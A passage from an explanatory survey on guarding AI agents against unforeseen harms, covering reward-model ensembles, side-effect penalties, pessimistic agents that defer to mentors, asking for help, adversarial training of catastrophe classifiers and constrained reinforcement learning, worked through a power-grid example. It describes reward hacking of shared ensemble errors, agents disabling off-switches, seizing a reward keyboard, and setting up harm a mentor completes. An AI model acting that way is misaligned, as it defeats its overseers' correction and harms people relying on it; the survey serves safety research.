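where the average runs over the models' scores r. For very large β this is the mean, and for very small β it is the lowest score. In between, the first two terms of its expansion are the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. With β = 1, the full formula gives the answer that fools four models a score of −10.4, so the variance rule is a poor approximation when models disagree this strongly.

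Early results were encouraging. Coste and his co-authors repeated the 2022 overoptimisation experiment with ensembles of five small reward models. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over single models, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Neither cautious rule showed any overoptimisation in this setting. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation. A single model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced its performance.

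#### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human comparisons. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when picking the best of 16 summaries, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time.

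This diversity improved results in a best-of-n test on summaries. When scored by a larger reward model, answers chosen by an average single model beat those of the original policy 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run and 90% for ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs.

The team then looked for faults that every member of the ensemble rewarded, and found five. About 8% of the answers in the assistant data were lists, compared with about half of the model's answers after reinforcement learning against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence they shared with the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Each fault also appeared when the team trained against individual members, so averaging could not remove it.

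Ensemble members trained on the same data can easily miss the same problem. Suppose each member is a weighted sum of features, fitted by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps. If the two options in every comparison have the same power grid safety margin, the weight on that margin never moves from its starting value. Members with different seeds start from slightly different values, usually all close to zero, so they barely disagree about the margin. Inverse reward design would keep the full range of prior uncertainty about that weight.

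Real reward models are more complicated, but the five in Coste's ensemble shared their pretrained model and all their data, and differed only in the initial values of the final layer and the order of the data. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles often estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Ensembles that use fewer resources can share even more. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaces three separate models with one that has three output layers, and reports that this performs about as well as the full ensemble.

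#### How much extra members add

If J models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine models worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have predicted fewer than one. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

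Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how this correlation affects a system that picks the answer with the highest average score out of K. The chosen answer's expected overrating is at most √(2v log K), where v is the variance of the averaged error, provided that errors have light tails and average zero for each prompt. If each model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point and the correlation is 0.39, the bound for the best of 32 answers is 2.6 points with one model, 1.8 with nine and 1.6 with an unlimited number.

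They also prove that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the models share. If you add any quantity that averages zero across answers to their true quality, and subtract it from every model's error, the scores stay the same. So if every model gives lists higher scores, those scores fit equally well with lists being better answers and with all the models overrating them. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence about quality from outside the scores.

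Afrin and Shihab tested five reward models on 120 school mathematics problems with computer-checkable answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem. The best single reward model selected a correct answer 7.5% of the time, the plain average of all five 10.0%, and the lowest-score rule 10.8%. Perfect selection would have reached about 37%. The differences between the three methods were within statistical noise, but the five-model average beat the typical single model by 2.8 percentage points. On a separate set of tests, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Afrin and Shihab also derived a bound that uses outside measures of quality, but with 80 pairs of answers it was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs.

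*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) doesn't rely on disagreement, and instead subtracts a penalty that grows as a response becomes less typical of what the language model normally writes. This could lower the score of a response that every member of an ensemble wrongly scores highly, if the response is unusual. Like the worst-case planner, it would also mark down good answers that are unusual.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

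Breaking expensive factory equipment interferes with almost anything a factory might be used for. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses this observation to avoid harm without guessing the true reward. Its method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals, on the theory that such changes also tend to affect its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have written.

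Let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

where R is the written reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the total attainable when doing nothing makes the penalty independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

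#### A crate in a corner

One of their tests comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). An agent has to get past a crate to reach a goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the crate into a corner, where it stays forever. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the crate sideways and can push it back later. The written reward counts only steps and reaching the goal. The researchers also deduct 10 points for a crate in a corner, but the agent never sees that deduction.

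In the version by Turner and his co-authors, reaching the goal earns 1 point, and later rewards count slightly less, so an ordinary agent takes the short route. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals with these attainable values:

| Action | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | Total change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Push the crate into the corner | 9 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
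| Push the crate sideways | 9 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

With λ = 0.67, the value used in the paper, the penalty for pushing the crate into the corner is 0.67 × 13/24, or 0.36 points. The penalty for pushing it sideways is 0.06. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal, so that step gets the full penalty of 0.67 and leaves 0.33 of the reward. If we ignore the small penalties for other moves, the short route scores −0.03 and the longer one 0.27, so the agent takes the longer route. If λ were above 1, the agent would never finish, because the penalty for the last step would be larger than the reward.

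The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble the true one. In the experiments, five randomly generated reward functions were enough. Turner and his co-authors take this as evidence that the attainable values of very different goals rise and fall together. In larger worlds it is hard to learn how well the agent could pursue many random goals, so *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used only one auxiliary reward. Its test world, SafeLife, generates random maps in which disturbances spread over time.

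#### Lost states and lost tasks

A simpler penalty asks whether the agent can still return to the baseline, the state the penalty uses for comparison. This gives bad incentives once any irreversible change has happened, because breaking one vase and breaking a hundred both earn the maximum penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead compare access to every possible state:

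penalty = average over states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can reach x from s. If the agent pushes a crate into a corner, it can no longer reach any state with the crate elsewhere, so the penalty is larger than for pushing the crate sideways. Attainable utility preservation is more general because its auxiliary goals can reward anything, and it penalises gains in the agent's ability to achieve those goals as well as losses.

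In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) derive a similar rule from the idea that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent earns extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks. If each task is to reach a particular state, n steps away, it contributes γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. But this gives the agent a reason to take food away from someone who is about to eat it, because a future task might involve the food. To fix this, they count n from either the current state or the baseline, whichever gives the larger number. The agent then gains nothing by saving food that would have been eaten anyway. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in worlds without chance events, this change removes every incentive to interfere and the rule gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

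#### What counts as the default

The penalties all compare the world with a baseline, and the choice of baseline decides which changes count as the agent's doing. Turner and his co-authors tested several versions in five small worlds:

| Agent | Avoids trapping the crate | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Saves a vase and leaves it safe | Lets a pallet reach a person |
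| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baseline: starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Baseline: agent never acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Penalty for losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent tries to stop the world from changing, so it blocks a pallet on its way to a worker. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, it rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects the reward, and puts the vase back to break as it would have anyway. Penalising only losses in what the agent can do gives it no reason to accept shutdown, since disabling the off-switch increases what it can do. The full method compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, and penalises both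 gains and losses. Turner and colleagues say relative reachability would probably pass all five tests with the same design choices.

Comparing step by step also has a weakness. Suppose an agent has to leave a house to go to a shop, and wind from the open door will knock over a vase. If the agent looks ahead, it is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. But once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door behind it. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with a world in which the agent has done nothing since the start. The vase is intact in that world, so the agent has a reason to close the door. They add that a baseline only describes what happens by default, which may be bad, and they leave the choice of baseline to future work.

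The auxiliary goals determine which changes count. As *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, these methods protect the agent's own options. An injury to a person therefore counts only if it changes what the agent could do later. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from a panel of overseers and adjusts λ to hold the long-run rate of observed violations near a target. Its guarantee requires some overseer to score a harmful action differently from the safe default, and the paper describes the method as less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

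### The power grid under each method

These methods limit an unforeseen harm only if some candidate reward or auxiliary goal registers it, and on the grid, registering it slightly is not enough.

Suppose the company's written reward subtracts one point per outage, and that nobody considered a blackout when writing it. If blackouts are a separate feature from ordinary outages, inverse reward design leaves the weight on them as uncertain as before. Under a candidate reward function that counts a blackout as x ordinary outages, a year with loosened thresholds is worth about −10 − 0.01x points, compared with −40 for leaving them alone. The worst-case planner therefore leaves the thresholds alone only if some candidate has x above 3,000. The engineers would set x at 100,000. If the prior stops at 500, the agent expects at worst −15 points and loosens the thresholds. If the features include only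 outages and test results, every candidate counts a blackout as one more outage, and planning for the worst case does not change the agent's choice.

An ensemble trained on the operators' monthly reports would also fail, because every member would learn to score quiet months highly. Using more random seeds wouldn't help, but training one member on different evidence, such as protection engineers' direct comparisons of threshold settings, might. Under the lowest-score rule, that member alone could stop the agent from loosening the thresholds. With an average of five members' scores, it would have to subtract more than 120 points for the loosened thresholds to outweigh the 30 points that each of the other four adds.

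Attainable utility preservation has a different problem, because loosening a threshold is easy to undo. Each Q_i assumes that the agent pursues the auxiliary goal from the next step on, and if a blackout would ruin that goal, the agent would start by restoring the thresholds. If it acts once a day, the penalty therefore includes only one day of blackout risk, about 0.003%. Even if a blackout would eliminate all the reward the agent could otherwise attain, λ would have to exceed one million to outweigh a gain of 30 points. Designers can instead measure the effect of loosening the thresholds and then doing nothing for a year. The penalty then includes the full 1% risk, and a λ above 3,000 is enough. But at that setting, any useful repair that changes the agent's attainable rewards by 1% also incurs a 30-point penalty. If the auxiliary goals concern only the software, such as keeping the code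 short, a blackout may hardly affect them, and then no reasonable λ would protect the grid.

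## Avoiding unprecedented events and asking for help

Suppose nobody has ever loosened the safety thresholds on the company's grid. An agent that refuses to be the first to do anything would leave them alone, even if its reward favoured the change and nobody had thought of blackouts. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that comes close to behaving this way and proved a bound on the chance that it does something unprecedented. It assumes the worst about how the world works, whereas the worst-case planners of the previous section assume the worst about what their designers want.

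### Planning for the worst plausible world

A world-model predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get, given the history so far and the action it takes. The agent starts with an infinite list of world-models, which can include every model a computer could run. Each has a positive prior weight, the weights sum to 1, and the agent updates them by Bayes' rule. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the grid company would have to rescale its scores.

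Before each action, the agent does three things:

1. It ranks the world-models by current weight and collects them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β, a number below 1 that the designers choose.
2. It works out each policy's expected reward in every collected world, keeps only the lowest figure, and picks the policy whose lowest figure is highest.
3. It decides whether to let a mentor, who may be a person or a known-safe policy, choose the action instead. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if the worst-case value is zero, the agent defers.

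Suppose the two heaviest models have weights of 0.90 and 0.07. Leaving the thresholds alone is worth 0.6 in both models, while loosening them is worth 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the first model and loosens the thresholds. With β = 0.95, it considers both models and leaves the thresholds alone, because the worst case is 0.6 for leaving them alone and 0.1 for loosening them.

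The agent needs a mentor because pessimism discourages it from experimenting, so it might never find out on its own that a new action is fine. The mentor acts in the agent's place rather than just watching for trouble. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one the supervisor would never carry out.

### Why the agent respects precedent

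An event, in their theorem, is any yes-or-no property of the history and the action just chosen, provided that a computer can check it within the limits on time and memory that the world-models also obey. "Somebody loosens a threshold" is an event. The theorem, called Probably Respecting Precedent, covers any such event E. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

the agent never makes E happen for the first time. Either the mentor does, or E never happens. Here w is the prior weight of the true world-model, and c depends on E in a way that the proof explains.

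1. Take the true world-model and make a copy that differs in one respect: once E has happened, the reward is zero forever. The list contains this copy, because checking for E takes little enough computing. Its prior weight is c times that of the true model.
2. Until E happens, the copy and the original make identical predictions, so no evidence can separate them. The copy's weight stays at exactly c times the original's.
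3. The true model can lose weight through bad luck, when the observations happen to favour a wrong model. But the chance that its weight ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. This is Doob's martingale inequality, and the reason is the same as for a gambler in a fair game who can't go into debt, whose chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by k is at most 1/k.
4. The models that the agent leaves out have a combined weight below 1 − β. If the copy's weight stays above 1 − β, the agent therefore always takes the copy into account.
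5. Any policy that would trigger E now has a worst-case value of zero, because the copy predicts no reward afterwards. If some other policy has a positive worst case, the agent prefers it. If none does, the agent defers to the mentor.

Suppose the copy has a millionth of the true model's prior weight, the true model has a weight of 0.5, and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure. Then 1 − β must be 0.01 × 0.000001 × 0.5, or five in a billion. The 1% covers all events whose copies have at least a millionth of the true model's weight together, because only step 3 involves chance, and that step concerns only the true model.

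The proof does not use the actual reward that follows E, so even if loosening the thresholds earned the highest possible reward, the agent would still probably not be the first to loosen them.

A millionth may be far too high, though. If each extra bit of program halves a model's prior weight, a millionth corresponds to a description of the event only about 20 bits long. If it takes 100 bytes to describe what counts as loosening a threshold, c is about 10⁻²⁴¹, and 1 − β has to be about 10⁻²⁴³. More data doesn't help, because the ratio between the copy's weight and the original's stays fixed until E happens, even if a long period in which the mentor takes every action raises the true model's weight close to 1. Designers could choose a prior in which changes to grid settings have short descriptions, but that would favour the kinds of event they can already name.

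### Catching up with the mentor

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. Both results hold with probability 1 if the agent's lists contain the true world-model and the true description of the mentor, and if the rewards it actually receives never fall below some positive minimum.

In the earlier example, demand passes 50 gigawatts for the first time whatever the agent does. Every action is therefore worth zero in the corresponding copy, and the agent defers to the engineers. They act, the reward turns out not to be zero, and Bayes' rule eliminates the copy. Such forced requests happen only finitely often. But with 1 − β at five in a billion, up to 200 million models can have enough weight at one time to force a request, so there could still be more requests than any team of engineers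 would tolerate.

The agent can also surpass its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns 1 and tails only 0.5. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

#### Harm that the agent prepares and the mentor completes

The coin example also shows a gap in the guarantee. Suppose an observer watches the choices and at some point becomes 99% certain that the coin isn't fair. This would have only a small probability if the mentor made every choice, but with the agent it is certain to happen. By the theorem, an agent with β close enough to 1 will almost never make the choice that takes the observer past 99%, so the mentor must make it. The agent fills the record with heads, and then an ordinary flip by the mentor completes the event.

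An agent on the grid might likewise set things up so that an engineer's routine switch causes the first blackout. Trust in the mentor must therefore cover the mentor's choices in situations the mentor would never have reached alone.

Chance causes a similar problem. If E is the blackout itself and loosening the thresholds gives it only a 1% chance of happening each year, the copy makes loosening look only slightly worse, and the benefit of fewer outages may outweigh that. The theorem still holds, because the agent defers when the blackout comes. It would be more useful to define E as the act of loosening the thresholds, but that act is unprecedented only if nobody has done it. If an engineer once loosened them during a repair and nothing went wrong, the act has a precedent. Designers could count a second loosening as a new event, but by the same rule the thousandth repair would also be a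 new event.

#### The price of pessimism

The agent does not distinguish between harmful and harmless novelty. Installing a new type of transformer is as unprecedented as loosening the thresholds, so an agent with a high enough β leaves it to the engineers. Cohen and Hutter still expect the agent to outperform people, because a 99% pessimistic agent would act on patterns that are 99% likely to be real, and people often miss such patterns. That seems plausible, but the agent in the worked example has β = 99.9999995%, and it may find few useful patterns it can be that sure of.

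Another informal argument concerns an agent whose operators type in its rewards. An ordinary Bayesian agent might try taking over the keyboard to see whether that increases its reward. A pessimistic agent would also consider a world in which rewards depend on how satisfied the operators really are, so it would expect little reward from taking over.

Nobody can run the full agent, because calculating weights for every computable world is intractable. The hope is that approximations will keep some of its properties. The performance results don't bound how long the agent takes to catch up, and such bounds are impossible in general because some mistakes are permanent.

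### Traps

Learning theory usually measures an agent by its regret, which is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so its average loss per step goes to zero. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example in which no algorithm can achieve this. In one world, action A earns a point at every step, while action B leads to a state that earns nothing ever again. In another world, the effects are swapped. If an agent doesn't know which world it is in and starts with a coin flip, it can expect to lose about half a million points over a million steps in either world. If it always starts with the same action, it loses about a million in one of them.

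The state that earns nothing is a trap. Most regret bounds avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent restarts after each episode. Others compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as a success. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for such bounds keep exploring and eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is acceptable when the agent can start again, as in a video game.

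*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) shows that predicting only the average result of each action isn't enough for a planner to avoid traps. Suppose a route reaches the goal in 100 steps but, in one of two possible worlds, carries a 10% chance of getting stuck for good. If the average prediction is the same in both worlds, a planner that looks fewer than 100 steps ahead behaves identically in both. In episodes of 1,000 steps, its losses in the two worlds total at least 45 steps.

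#### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy's own solution lets the agent delegate an action to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. These requirements are weak, since an advisor who acts at random meets them if every action is safe.

The agent considers finitely many hypotheses, each of which describes both the world and the advisor. It picks one at random according to their current weights, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. But it takes an action only if the advisor has some chance of taking it under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. The pessimistic imitator described earlier uses a similar rule.

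If the agent plans over a horizon of h steps, its average loss per step shrinks as h^(−1/4), and the number of delegations grows as h^(1/4). Making the horizon 10,000 times longer cuts the loss per step to a tenth and produces ten times as many delegations, spread over 10,000 times as many steps. Unlike the results for the pessimistic agent, these bounds hold for finite horizons. But the bound on the loss is multiplied by the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5. With 100 hypotheses, and ignoring an unspecified constant, the bound is too loose to rule out any level of loss until the horizon passes about a trillion steps. The bounds also apply only to small worlds with a finite number of states, whereas a power grid is probably never in exactly the same state twice.

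### Asking in unfamiliar situations

To handle endless variety, an agent must be able to reuse advice from one situation in another. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, made this into an assumption called local generalisation. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. For some constant L and any two situations x and x′,

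|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Advice from a similar situation is almost as safe as fresh advice. If L is 0.01 per gigawatt, copying what the engineers did when demand was 0.1 gigawatts lower adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

The agent tries to maximise the product of these chances over all T steps, which is its chance of getting through the whole run. Small risks add up over a long run, so a low average risk is not enough, and the total risk has to go to zero.

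Similarity alone doesn't make this possible. Suppose the line from 0 to 1 is divided into 10,000 sections, and the safe action in each section is independent of the others. An agent takes a million steps at random points on the line but asks only 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and gets about half of them wrong. With L = 1, each wrong action lowers the chance of survival by only 0.0025 percentage points on average, but after about 450,000 of them that chance is roughly one in 77,000. Plaut and his co-authors prove that, in the worst case, any agent whose questions become rarer and rarer is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in a long enough run, even if the mentor never would.

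The solution is to assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One version limits the class's Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on an ideal learner. Another limits its VC dimension, the largest number of situations in which the class allows every combination of answers. This version also requires that situations don't cluster too tightly in unpredictable places.

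Under either assumption, the algorithm proposes an action using a standard learning method, which gives more weight to policies that have matched the mentor's past answers. The agent takes that action only if its situation is close enough to one in which it asked for help and the mentor took the same action. Otherwise, it asks for help. The learning method limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking limits how much harm each mistake can do. When one number describes a situation, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor shrinks as T^(−1/3), and the number of questions grows as T^(5/6), ignoring constants and logarithms.

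The agent never sees a reward and learns only from the mentor's actions, so a reward function that mislabels catastrophes can't mislead it. Its safety depends instead on the mentor's record and the measure of distance. If the description of the grid leaves out the safety margin, a day with loosened thresholds can look identical to a day with intact ones. Advice that was safe on one day may then be disastrous on the other, which violates local generalisation. The agent won't ask for help, because nothing looks unfamiliar to it.

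#### Earning reward in a world with traps

That paper covers only the avoidance of catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) showed that much the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in a world with traps and infinitely many states. Each step earns at most one point, so a mistake can lose at most one point per remaining step. If the agent's extra risk of catastrophe adds up to r over a run of T steps, its regret is therefore at most about T × r.

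Regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. The exponent is always below 1, so the agent asks less and less often in the long run, but for large n the exponent is close to 1. The table uses only this formula, without constants or logarithms.

| Features | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
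| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

These are upper bounds, and an agent might need to ask far less often. Plaut and his co-authors expect that giving the agent recorded examples at the start would help a lot, since it wouldn't have to ask for help in every region. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, because it takes a lot of computation and needs exact distances between situations, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar ones.

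#### When nobody is there to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. The agent can either do nothing, which always earns zero, or follow an existing policy that works well in familiar situations. The policy can earn at most 1 but lose any amount, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always follows the policy on its first step can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that regret grows slowly.

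Liaw and Plaut's algorithm does nothing outside a trusted region whose radius is the logarithm of T, the number of steps. Inside the region, it acts in each neighbourhood until the evidence shows that acting there does more harm than good. For any fixed distribution of situations, regret grows more slowly than T. Over a million steps the radius is about 14, so the agent may accept a loss of up to about 14L in a single step to learn. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no loss in this model is irreparable if the run is long enough.

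The agent also learns from the reward it observes after each action, and the theorem assumes this reward is correct apart from random noise. On the grid, acting on loosened thresholds would seem beneficial year after year.

### Whether agents know when to ask

These algorithms need an agent that can tell when a situation is unfamiliar. Current agents often seem unable to do so. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents doing long tasks in areas such as software engineering and computer use acknowledged no risk in 97% of their unsafe actions, and 75% of those actions were irreversible. Noticing a first mistake didn't help the agents recover either. In software engineering, they recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed it.

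Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, directly tested asking for help in CoinRun, a video game where the agent must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In 1,000 test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent could ask an expert trained on such levels for moves. The problem here is goal misgeneralisation rather than a faulty reward, but the experiment tests the same ability to recognise a new situation.

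Help always improved the results. But an agent that asked when it was uncertain about its next move mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better. A separate detector of unusual images did about as well as random asking when it used the agent's internal representation of the game, and worse when it used the raw picture.

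To find out why, the researchers trained two rules for when to ask for help. They trained them on the test levels, which a real system couldn't do. With the rule based on the raw picture, the agent asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. With the rule based only on the agent's internal representation, it asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, since running right had always been enough. Any measure of familiarity based on that representation would miss the change.

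In a larger comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert. They trained more than 2,600 policies across 19 simulated environments, and the agents did not interact with the expert during training. No method was consistently best, and all of them fell well short of a policy trained with access to the expert and the test conditions. Danesh and colleagues attribute the gap to the simple kinds of rule the methods choose from, not to how the methods choose among them.

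## Detectors, constraints, proofs and approval of actions

An agent that can't tell when it is in trouble needs an outside check. Developers can add a judge, a separate measure of harm, a proof that the agent follows a written rule, or a person who approves each action. These safeguards don't depend on a single score for outcomes, but each protects only against harm it can detect.

### A judge for catastrophes

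In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed using a separate judge, which he called an oracle, to identify catastrophes. The agent earns ordinary reward, while the judge reads transcripts of what the agent observed and did. A transcript counts as catastrophic if the agent made a terrible decision in response to observations it should have been able to handle. There is no time to consult the judge once the agent is at work, so the judge checks transcripts beforehand. These transcripts can be hypothetical, so training can begin before the agent has acted in the world.

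The ideal version has three steps:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment.
2. If the judge finds a catastrophic transcript, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and go back to the first step.
3. If the judge finds none, let the agent act for real.

This process provably ends if the agent is a competent learner, because it learns something about which decisions to avoid from each catastrophic transcript. But a full search for such transcripts is impractical. If an environment can return any of ten readings at each of 100 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of readings. Adversarial training replaces the full search with a second AI system that plays the part of the environment and wins if the transcript is catastrophic. The agent is given a real task only after this adversary has failed many times in a row.

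For unforeseen harms, this improves on writing a list. The grid's engineers would only have to recognise the danger when the adversary produced a transcript of the agent loosening the thresholds before a heatwave, without having to imagine it beforehand. Christiano didn't think people could do this alone for powerful systems, whose catastrophic actions might look harmless. He wanted the judge to be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the agent in training.

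The proposal also assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. If the judge goes by observations alone, no such policy exists, because in some possible environment the agent observes a blackout whatever it does. Developers therefore have to restrict the environments or ask the judge to assess decisions instead of events. An agent trained on decisions learns to avoid actions that could be known in advance to end badly, which is a weaker aim than preventing every catastrophe. Choosing a dangerous setting does not count as a catastrophic decision if nobody could have known it was dangerous.

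#### Injuries in stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports on a project that Christiano had suggested. A language model continued short stories by one sentence, and a classifier had to reject any sentence that introduced an injury. An injury that the classifier missed stood in for a catastrophe. The team trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples, paid people to write injuries it would miss, and retrained it on the ones it did miss. In a later round, the writers had a tool that suggested word changes to lower the classifier's score.

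People using the tool needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, they needed 20 minutes for the original and 44 for the final one. The remaining failures also tended to be subtler. In one, a character who has just died sees her father smiling at her in the afterlife, which implies that he is dead too. But when the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, they still found direct injuries that it missed.

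An ordinary test would not have revealed the improvement, because the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in a set of 100,033 fresh examples. Both were this reliable because the team had set a very strict threshold, which rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. These rejections barely reduced the quality of the output, since the language model could write another sentence. Rejecting a quarter of harmless repairs to a power grid would do much more harm.

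In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues couldn't get a language model to do the attacking. Automated attacks have since become very effective. They have produced gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers, and developers can now retrain reward models on such examples. This works for gibberish because anyone can label it as bad. Ziegler and colleagues chose injuries for the same reason, and they assumed an overseer who could recognise a catastrophe in any new example. If an adversary showed the operators a quiet month in which thresholds had been loosened, they would label it "safe", and training on that label would make matters worse.

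### Limits on measured costs

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm out of the reward altogether. In the standard formulation, which Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, set out in their survey, the agent has a reward and one or more separate cost functions. It must

maximise expected total reward, subject to J_i ≤ ε_i for every cost i

where J_i summarises how much of cost i the policy incurs, and ε_i is the most that the designers allow.

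Suppose the grid company tracks blackouts separately from reward and allows at most one in 100,000 years. Loosening the thresholds raises the yearly risk to 1%, so the agent can't do it, however many outages it would prevent. A penalty in the reward would have had to exceed 3,000 points to stop the agent, the same figure as for the worst-case planner. With a constraint, nobody has to work out how large the penalty should be. The loss in capability is the reward the agent could get only by exceeding the limit, which is small if the limit is well chosen.

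If the summary J_i is the expected total, a limit on it still allows rare disasters. For example, a limit of one hour without power per customer on average allows a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 hours. Designers can instead limit the probability that the total exceeds some level, but this doesn't restrict how far above that level it goes. They can also require the agent to satisfy a condition at every step. For complex systems, they may be unable to write that condition as a formula, and then they have to train a function to check it.

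These limits cover only costs that somebody decided to measure. If the company's cost functions cover only injuries to staff and leaks of customer data, an agent can loosen the thresholds without exceeding any limit. The guarantee by Chittepu and colleagues is the same kind of constraint with a learned cost, since a language model passes only if its measured harmfulness is low enough. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez include the right objective in their definition of safe reinforcement learning, and note that no algorithm can make an agent safe without it.

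#### Planning for the worst years

Other methods keep a single measure of loss but give more weight to its worst values, usually by using conditional value at risk (CVaR). At the 99% level, CVaR is the average loss over the worst 1% of cases. The table applies CVaR to the grid, with losses measured in outages per year and all years without a blackout assumed to be alike.

| | Thresholds intact | Thresholds loosened |
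| --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss, blackout counted as one outage | 40 | 10 |
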